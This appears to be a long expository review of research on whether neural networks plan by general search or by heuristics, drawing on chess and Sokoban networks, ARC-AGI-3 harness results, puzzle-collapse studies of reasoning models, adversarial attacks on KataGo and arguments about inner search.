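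No study seems to have measured look-ahead in chess networks of several sizes. Sandmann and colleagues come closest. They applied the logit lens to Leela networks with widths from 256 to 768 and 10 or 15 layers, and found forgotten puzzles in all of them. But they ran the patching, attention and probe tests on only one network, so their results do not show whether wider or deeper networks look further ahead.

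A direct test would be to train networks of several sizes, with the same design and on the same games, and run the look-ahead tests on the same puzzles. Small networks would fail many of the hard puzzles, but the comparison could still work because the tests also gave clear results on puzzles that Leela got wrong. Researchers could check whether a small network fails because it does not represent the future moves or because its later layers suppress the solution.

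## Learned planning in Sokoban networks

Leela chooses a chess move in a single forward pass, so any look-ahead has to fit into that pass. Networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban can keep computing on the same position, and researchers have learned more about how they plan than about how Leela does. Researchers have read a network's plans from its activations, changed those plans, followed them through training and partly worked out how the network constructs them.

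### Pushes that cannot be undone

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Research levels are usually 10 × 10 grids with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets.

Suppose a dead-end corridor has one target at its entrance, and a box and another target at its far end. A second box stands beside the entrance. Pushing it onto the nearest target blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the box inside. In one common scoring scheme, a box on a target earns 1 point, finishing the level earns 10 and each step subtracts 0.1, so this push earns 1 point immediately but gives up the 10. A heuristic such as "push each box to the nearest target" works on many levels but makes this one unsolvable. A player who works out the consequences first would push the second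 box out of the way.

### A network with no built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network on Sokoban without giving it the rules of the game or a search procedure. They called the design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC.

Each layer of a DRC stores a short list of numbers for every square of the board. At each update, the layer changes a square's numbers using the board, the numbers stored for nearby squares and a summary of the whole grid. The main version, DRC(3,3), runs through its three layers three times before each move, giving nine layers of computation in sequence. It keeps its stored numbers from one move to the next, so it can continue a calculation it has already started.

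After a billion training steps, Guez and colleagues tested this network and several others on levels that were not in the training set:

| Network | Planning method built into the design | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | none | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | none | 92% |
| I2A | simulates future moves | 84% |
| LSTM, with memory not arranged as a grid | none | 74% |
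| ATreeC | search tree | 57% |
| VIN | spreads estimated values across a map | 56% |

The networks with built-in planning methods did worse than most of the general ones. But the LSTM also did poorly, so memory and repeated computation are not enough by themselves. A DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so it can easily store a fact about a square at the matching position.

### Larger networks, fewer levels and more time

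Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. They trained both on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels, and the larger network generalised better at each size. With 10,000 training levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for the smaller network. When tested with seven boxes instead of four, the larger network lost 3.5% of its performance and the smaller one lost 18.5%.

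In modular division, by contrast, extra width made networks more likely to memorise first. In the Sokoban comparison, according to Guez and colleagues, DRC(3,3) has only about 300,000 more parameters than DRC(1,1) but uses about three times as much computation. Its extra layers and repeats let it compute in more sequential steps, so the result is better evidence that sequential computation helps than that extra storage does.

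They also tried to separate the effects of layers and repeats. A network with one layer repeated nine times did worse than DRC(3,3). One with nine different layers and no repeats learned more slowly at first but reached a similar score to DRC(3,3), and did better on a harder set of levels, with 94% against 91.5%. Repeating the same layers within a move is therefore not essential, although the nine-layer network did carry its memory from one move to the next.

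Finally, they made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the networks more computation on an unchanged board. These "thinking steps" improved the DRC networks' results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5% but did not help the LSTM. There is no obvious reason why waiting would help a network that reacted to each board with fixed rules, but the improvement alone does not show what the extra computation does.

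### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside a DRC(3,3). They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself. Put together, the predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

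Bush and colleagues then tested whether these plans affect what the network does, using levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. They added the pattern that the probe associates with "never" to the stored numbers for the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that follows that route. They counted an intervention as successful if the network solved the level by the long route.

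| Change made in | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test than one on hand-designed levels, using about 24,000 data points from the most difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Interventions based on the probe made a box go in the chosen direction 49% of the time. This figure includes directions that would have left the box stuck, and the network often didn't move the box in those directions. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted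 a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

The probe for the player's movements had much less influence on these levels, at 7%. The player's route seems to matter mainly when the player is walking without a box, as in the levels Bush and colleagues built. Both teams suggest that the network mainly plans where boxes should go and fits the player's walking around that.

The plans also improve with more computation. When Bush and colleagues gave the network five thinking steps, or 15 extra passes through its layers, the decoded plans better predicted what it later did. The researchers also built levels like the blocked-corridor example, with corridors of different lengths. To solve at least half of the levels at a given length, the network needed no thinking steps for corridors two squares long, two steps for 10 squares, and three for 14. In the decoded plans, the route grew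 backward from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the network changed its plan for the first box.

### Pacing to gain time

During ordinary play, the network gets no thinking steps, and each step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their DRC sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, then carried on. They counted 13,702 such cycles on medium levels. Most started in the first five steps, when a hasty push can do the most damage.

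One explanation is that the network wanders by accident. Another is that training rewarded pacing because it gives the network time to improve its plan before it commits to a push. Several results favour the second explanation:

- Plans were worse at the start of a cycle than at the same point in levels without one, and they improved faster during the cycle.
- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
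- When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equal number of thinking steps, the network followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of levels.

They also retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the network stood still, while the total number of steps it spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same. Some cycles could still be accidents, and a probe on the network's activations could barely detect whether the network was in a cycle. So the network may have learned to pace without representing that it is pacing.

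### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues trained their network for 250 million steps and saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes at each checkpoint because the correct labels depend on how the network plays at that stage. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each checkpoint solved with five thinking steps than without them.

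Across the 50 checkpoints, the two measures rose together. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans accurately, and it became able to improve a plan during thinking steps at about the same point. The plan representations had largely formed within the first fifth of training, although they were still slightly less accurate than in the finished network.

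Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network for much longer, about two billion steps, and measured the planning effect as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of it appeared within the first 70 million steps, or 3.5% of training. It grew a little more until about 200 million, then stayed level on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The network's overall skill kept growing:

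| Training steps | Ordinary levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

This is the closest that research on game-playing networks has come to dating a switch from heuristics to a general algorithm. The switch in modular addition came late in training, whereas planning in Sokoban appeared while the network was still learning to play. Nobody has identified an earlier method that planning replaced, so the early network may have used heuristics or may simply have played badly.

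The timing evidence is also correlational. As a network gets better at Sokoban, its plans could become clearer and its gains from thinking time larger without either causing the other. The interventions establish that plans affect behaviour in the finished network, but Bush and colleagues did not report them for each checkpoint. Intervening at each checkpoint would show whether the first plans to appear already controlled the network's moves.

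### How the plan grows on a small board

Probes reveal what a plan contains but not how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure by examining the parameters of a trained DRC(3,3). Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number per square of the board. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels represent future movement. A high value for a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Erasing the values these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

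The following simplified example uses an invented board:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | | |
| **B** | | box | | wall | |
| **C** | | | | | |
| **D** | | | | | target |

The network first marks squares next to important objects. At the box, it marks possible pushes right and down from B2. Near the target, it marks the last push of a possible route, either down from C5 or right from D4.

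Small grids of parameters, called kernels, then extend these marks. A forward kernel for "right" raises the value of a square if the square to its left already has a high "right" value, so the mark at B2 spreads to B3. A backward kernel does the reverse, so the mark at D4 spreads to D3 and then D2. These kernels encode the rule that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. Other kernels make turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue paths straight.

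| Stage | From the box | From the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right from B2, down from B2 | down from C5, right from D4 |
| 2 | right from B3, down from C2 | down from B5, right from D3 |
| 3 | wall at B4 cancels right from B3, then from B2 | right from D2 |
| 4 | down from B2 and C2 remains | joins the route at D2 |

The wall at B4 puts a negative value in the movement channels. The same kernels that extended the route carry this value back along the route, erasing its last steps so that another route can replace it. The paper calls this a form of backtracking. Where routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the others. In the example, the remaining plan is to push the box down twice and then right three times.

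The real network extends several routes at once and stores graded values instead of simple marks. It also has separate channels for the near and distant future, so two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times. The researchers found similar kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

### Whether the network searches

Bush and colleagues compare this process to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. They report many examples in which the network drops a route that cannot work, or plans to put two boxes on one target and then sends one of them elsewhere. But they chose these examples by looking at decoded plans, so the examples do not show how often the network corrects its plans in this way.

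Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They could not find a value attached to each plan. The number of thinking steps the network needed on a level also had little relation to the number of positions examined by A*, a conventional search algorithm.

The mechanism described a year later falls between these views. The network develops competing routes, and a blocked route loses because of where it leads, which meets the main part of the definition of search. But the competition between two workable routes seems to depend on the strength of their activations, and the researchers have not shown that this strength measures how good each route is. The network might often settle on a workable route without comparing it with better ones.

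### How general the planner is

The planner works well outside its training conditions. Bush and colleagues found that it planned routes on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards with no player. In the examples they show, the network found a new route when they added a wall partway through a level. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route.

To test larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part of the DRC, which accepts only the board size used in training, with simple probes that read the next move from the stored numbers. Without retraining the rest, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 levels within the original size. It solved zig-zag mazes up to 15 × 15 squares but none larger, however many thinking steps it had. Strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 later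 allowed it to solve a level on a 40 × 40 board. A fully general algorithm would not need this adjustment, but the result suggests that the original procedure was sound and that its signal faded over long routes.

All of these tests keep the same objective, so they don't show whether the network could pursue a different goal under the same rules, such as keeping boxes away from targets. The network starts its routes at boxes and targets, stores directions of movement in fixed channels and has the effect of a push built into its kernels. Bush and colleagues suspect that it learned a method suited specifically to Sokoban, where it is obvious which squares to plan from. Guez and colleagues found that the same design learned other puzzles and some Atari games well, but they trained a new network for each. So although the design is fairly general, the planner inside a trained network appears to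 be specific to its game.

### What repetition adds, and which heuristics remain

A network seems to need repeated computation to improve a plan, but not to form one. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, which has no memory and computes each move from scratch. A probe could predict its box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, so it too represented long plans, which it built up through its layers. But its plans did not improve over successive moves, and it did not benefit from thinking steps. It solved 59.4% of medium levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% with less than half as many parameters. DRC(1,1), which makes only one pass per move, still used thinking steps and pacing to improve its plans, because its memory let it resume them, but its plans were less accurate far into the future.

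The same distinction applies to transformers that search a graph in one forward pass, since their number of layers limits how far the search can reach. A DRC can search farther by running longer, but only until its signal fades.

The network still relies on some heuristics. It tends to take straight routes, and it makes greedy pushes when it has too little time. On levels that it solved only when given six thinking steps, it placed the first box on a target about four steps too early without them. On another level, it endlessly tried to put two boxes on the same target. More time can also hurt: the network solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. An external search program guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hardest levels in ten hours, while a nine-layer DRC working alone solved 80% in less than 48 minutes, so the learned planner did not make explicit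 search redundant.

The slow decline of the planning effect on medium levels may be another sign of heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that, late in training, the network learned better heuristics for when to stop and think, so forced thinking steps helped less. If so, the network kept acquiring heuristics long after it had learned to plan, and used them to decide how much to plan.

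## What the behaviour of the largest systems shows

Most of the largest AI systems are closed, so outsiders judge them mainly by what they get right and wrong. Their scores rose very fast in 2025 and 2026, but either a general algorithm or many well-combined heuristics could produce a high score.

A score also measures the performance of a whole system. A modern system may write pages of reasoning, keep notes and run programs, so its score may provide little evidence about what the network computes in one forward pass.

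### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by acting. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed. A model is connected to the game by a program called a harness, which controls how much of its own past the model can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

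With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the hidden reasoning that Astra produced between moves, and it condensed long conversations instead of letting them overflow. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much hidden reasoning a model writes before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
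|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the better memory, reasoning effort hardly mattered. With the Standard harness it mattered a lot, though not consistently, since "none" beat "low".

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing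 that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

The harness does not explain the whole rise in scores between models. On the same Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The most widely shared comparison, 99.9% against 7.8%, uses scores from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

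With the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. A system that tried moves at random until something worked would need far more. Astra's notes contained plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms in one game. So the system as a whole does model the game and plan in it, but these results don't show where in the system the planning happens.

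### In the network, in text or in a program

A system can carry out a search in at least three places.

A large model can carry out a multi-step procedure within a single forward pass, as the small transformers that merged paths through a graph did, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can run in sequence. Latent planning also happens within the forward pass.

A model can also search by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next forward pass, so it can take as many steps as fit in its context window. It can propose a move, find that the move leads to a dead end, and try another. Each forward pass does only a small part of the work, so the network might need only good heuristics for proposing and judging steps.

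A network can also write a program to do the search. ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. Astra wrote new tools for each game, including search algorithms. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it started with maze_solver.py, added separate solvers for combat and patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is search by any usual definition, but ordinary code carried it out. The network had to know what kind of program to write, which it could have learned from the many search programs in its training text.

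The bottom row of the table therefore doesn't show what Astra can do in a single forward pass. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it could write visible notes and act many times, with a record of its earlier actions. Those runs were also the most expensive on both harnesses, so Astra was clearly still doing a lot of computation.

### What models solve without written reasoning

Researchers can study what a network does internally by making it answer immediately. A common test uses two-hop questions, where the second lookup depends on the answer to the first. To answer "In which country was the composer of *The Magic Flute* born?", a model must identify the composer and then recall where he was born. Models often fail such questions when they have to answer immediately, even if they can answer each half.

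*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested a version that requires no stored knowledge. The input gives three people's birth years and says that three other people were born in the same years as them, for instance:

- Ana was born in 1980, Ben in 1991 and Carl in 1975.
- Dina was born in the same year as Ben, Eli in the same year as Carl, and Fay in the same year as Ana.
- In which year was Dina born?

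None of the models, including those with eight billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy of guessing among the three years. Changing the wording, answer format or network design did not help. The researchers saw a first sign of the ability only at that largest size. Remembering the sentences was not the difficulty, since transformers keep every token of the input available.

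This failure is striking because these models are far larger than the ones that learned to search graphs, and a two-step lookup is about the simplest kind of composition. A general procedure for following links would handle it. However, the small graph networks were trained only on such problems, whereas ordinary text may create little training pressure to solve them without writing out the intermediate step.

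*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes an explanation for models' failures on two-step questions about facts stored in their parameters. A model works through a question layer by layer, so the second lookup has to happen in the upper layers. The paper hypothesises that training on single facts teaches those layers only to turn a result into an output, which leaves them unable to look up anything new. It suggests a looped design that runs the same layers repeatedly, so that the model can use what they learned at either step. The Sokoban networks had a similar design and benefited from extra passes.

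Two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, can solve some multi-step problems with only filler, such as a row of dots or a counting sequence, between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* traced how they do this in fact retrieval, multi-part arithmetic and string manipulation. Attention carries information from the question to the filler positions and from there to the answer. When the researchers replaced the stored activations at those positions with those from another example, the model's answer changed to match that example, so part of the computation was happening at the filler positions.

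Filler tokens such as dots let a network do more computation in parallel. When a model writes down an intermediate result, that result enters the first layer at the next position. Dots carry no information, so they can't pass results on this way, and the longest chain of dependent steps still has to fit into the network's layers.

These results suggest that silent multi-step computation grows with scale, from almost nothing at eight billion parameters to a useful level in the largest open models. We can't estimate a growth rate from them, because the tasks and training differ as well as the model sizes. The results also don't show which procedure the models use. A model that answers a two-hop question correctly might have a general way of chaining lookups, or separate routes for common kinds of question.

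### Puzzles with a difficulty dial

Another approach is to let models write as much as they like and make a puzzle steadily harder without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed study from Apple. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present.

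The models were among the best reasoning systems of early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size, at around seven to nine disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models began to write less, although they had room for more. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm.

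On average, Claude made its first error after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. The standard method for twelve disks starts by moving the top ten to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the ten-disk solution. A system carefully running this method would make the same opening moves in both puzzles, with the same chance of an error. Claude apparently did something different when given the bigger puzzle.

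### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argues that the test itself caused much of the collapse. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted those cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials.

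The River Crossing objection is right, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases. The objection about output length is weaker. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before that. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could run out of space. The program is good evidence that the models had the algorithm available in some form, but poor evidence that they devised it, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

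Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, which removed the pressure on output length, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only cases that had a solution. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that held four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

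The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so this routine doesn't work and the solver has to search for a less obvious sequence. Gemini did well when it could repeat one routine and worst when it had to search. This suggests that it may be weak at search, but ten trials per puzzle on one model are only tentative evidence.

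### Collapse without a change of method

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) centres on the hypothesis that as puzzles get harder, accuracy should decline gradually if models reason algorithmically and collapse if they match patterns. The paper tests six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. It reports abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50 points, which look like heuristics failing on problems they don't cover. Gains on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others.

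A sharp drop in accuracy on larger puzzles does not by itself show that a solver lacks a general algorithm. A solver that runs the correct Tower of Hanoi algorithm and gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish 97% of five-disk puzzles without a mistake, 77% of eight-disk ones and under 2% of twelve-disk ones, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, develop this idea into a theory. At each step of a long, repetitive task, attention should pick out a few relevant tokens, but it also picks up a little from the irrelevant ones. These small errors build up with the length of the task, and when their total crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. The predicted accuracy depends on the task's length c, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can plausibly push the output:

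accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where r is the noise rate and c is the length. For a hypothetical noise rate of 0.0001, the formula gives an accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400.

They compared the formula with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks in a random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and supplied an algorithm that gives the disk to move at each step. Accuracy still fell with length, along the predicted curve. For long multiplication, they had the model treat numbers as polynomials, so that 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and each digit carries a label for its place. Flash, the weaker model, was more accurate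 with this prompt than Pro was with an ordinary one, as expected if confusion between similar tokens causes the errors.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, and Raju and Netrapalli did not measure attention inside the models. But their main point, that a collapse alone cannot distinguish a noisy algorithm from a set of heuristics, does not depend on the whole theory. A model may also have the right method and still give a wrong answer. For example, the chess network Leela sometimes finds the winning move and then overrides it.

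Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed on ordinary addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors followed no smooth curve as the numbers got longer. They suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one fixed procedure digit by digit, its errors matched the formula. If they are right, the model could carry out an exact method for addition but didn't use one consistently unless instructed to. Claude's early error with twelve disks looks like another example of this.

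Even the newest of these models, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, came before GPT-6 Astra, so the sizes at which they failed do not establish limits on current systems. The argument about how to interpret a collapse does not depend on which model is tested.

### Skill with narrow rules underneath

A system can score very well on ordinary inputs while relying on narrow rules. Go programs are the best-documented example. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

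In Go, a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. An opponent lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounded it. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. Counting a group's empty neighbours is a simple, exact procedure that works for any shape, so KataGo was evidently using some other method that is nearly always right in normal games. Its hand-written search did not prevent the mistake, because the search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The same trick worked against other strong programs, and human experts learned to use it unaided.

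Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for the same gap in a model of planetary motion. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted them well. Newton's law of gravitation explains all the orbits, so they trained the model a little further to predict the forces on the planets and checked whether its predictions followed the law. The predictions did not, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and varied from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers conclude that the model had learned heuristics specific to its task.

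One could fairly object that the model may have had a good general method for the task it was trained on and none for the one it was tested on. A single planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse, and one can predict its path accurately without any concept of force, as Kepler did before Newton. But the experiment does show that the model learned to predict orbits very well without learning the underlying law.

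That defence is weaker for KataGo, because judging whether a group is alive is part of the game it was trained to win. KataGo's weakness was also hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Some of these methods stopped the known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained opponent. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

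## Whether the trends point to one general search process

KataGo runs an explicit search but still has a blind spot, because the search relies on a network full of narrow rules. Some people expect large models to end up running one general search process, because they think training favours such a process as a network takes on more tasks. They made most of this argument between 2019 and 2022, before most of the experiments on chess and Sokoban networks, so those experiments are a fair test of it.

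### Why training might favour a single search

Johnswentworth argues that people seem to have a way of planning that is not tied to any one job. The same person can find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, deal with neighbours' complaints about a party and moderate online debates, and do a decent job of each without having practised it.

Efficient planning needs heuristics, though, and heuristics tend to be specialised. Straight-line distance to the destination helps a driver but not someone moderating a debate. Johnswentworth gives two reasons why this need not rule out a general process. First, a process can produce heuristics as it needs them, for example by problem relaxation. This means ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easy problem that remains and using the answer as a guide to the full one. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives the straight line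 to the exit. Second, many heuristics depend more on a person's circumstances than on the goal. Someone short of time benefits from looking for a free hour first, whether they are planning a workout, a holiday or a trip to the grocery store.

Search also breaks problems into smaller problems of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might consist of a route to Sacramento and another from there. A process can call itself on both halves if it accepts any start and end point, but not if it was built only for Los Angeles to Seattle. By this argument, a network could benefit from a search that accepts different goals even if its training rewarded only one final goal.

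The last argument is that training favours compact solutions. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary without hurting performance, so it fills a larger share of the space that training explores. A single search process that serves many tasks would be more compact than a separate set of rules for each. Johnswentworth concludes that a system might gain abilities rapidly if it grokked general-purpose search after learning many general heuristics.

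Hubinger and colleagues add a simple model of why variety matters. Suppose a network faces N types of situation, each requiring a completely different response. Training can spend its effort tuning the response to each type, or it can build a network that works out a response when the situation arises. Measure effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate responses. Let P be the total effort of training, x the effort the network supplies itself on each occasion, and f(x) what training must spend to make the network capable of that. Each situation then receives:

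(P − f(x)) / N + x

The effort of training is divided among all the types, but the network can apply all of its own effort to whichever one it faces. With invented values of P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², the best choice of x changes quickly as the variety grows:

| Types of situation | Best x | Bits from tuning, per type | Total bits, per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
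| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With ten types of situation, the network's own search supplies 0.5% of the total, and with 200 it supplies all of it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One is that no heuristic works for more than one type, although johnswentworth expects many to carry over. The model also includes the time needed to run the search only as an upper limit on x.

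### Whether larger networks find simpler solutions

Evan Hubinger wrote two posts on why a network with spare parameters might still be compact. Both discuss double descent, a pattern in which error on unseen examples falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the pattern in image classifiers and in transformers that translate between languages.

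Error on new examples peaks at about the size where a network can just fit its training examples. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, there is effectively only one way for a network of that size to fit the data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels destroys its overall structure. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, some of which work well on new examples. Training tends to find the good ones, though OpenAI's researchers did not understand why.

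Hubinger (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, argues that among networks that fit their training data, larger ones are simpler, apart from noise in their parameters. If a large and a small network both fit the data perfectly, the data cannot explain why the large one does better on new examples. The difference must then come from a built-in preference of the training process, which he takes to be roughly a preference for simplicity. He regards a search with an objective as a simple, compressed policy, so he sees this as a reason to expect such searches in larger models.

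The argument applies only to networks with no training error. A language model that reads most of its text once, and has to guess words nobody could predict with certainty, always has some training error. A commenter on Hubinger's post adds that double descent disappears if researchers stop training once performance on held-out examples stops improving.

Another commenter objects to the word "simple", pointing out that a function can be smooth without having a short description, or have a short description without being smooth. A tall square wave, for example, jumps abruptly between two values, but one line of code can describe it. So if training prefers smooth functions, it may not prefer short programs, and many short programs do not search.

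According to Chicago Booth, Polson and Sokolov argue that double descent depends on the assumptions made about parameters before seeing any data. In their example, two rules fit the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One adds 4 each time and has two parameters. The other has four parameters and uses a cubic equation, such as (−x³ + 9x² + 23)/11, to turn each number x into the next. After 11, the simpler rule predicts 15 and the cubic rule predicts −19.9. Their method favours the simpler rule because the cubic one spreads its probability over a much larger range of possible parameters. If they are right, size alone does not lead networks to simpler solutions, because the result also depends on how researchers set up the training.

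### Search takes computing time

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) objects to the compactness argument. Programmers want short programs because their time usually costs more than a computer's, and the shortest solution is often a search. Bogosort, an extreme case, shuffles a list at random until the list is in order. It is about the shortest sorting program there is, but it is extremely slow.

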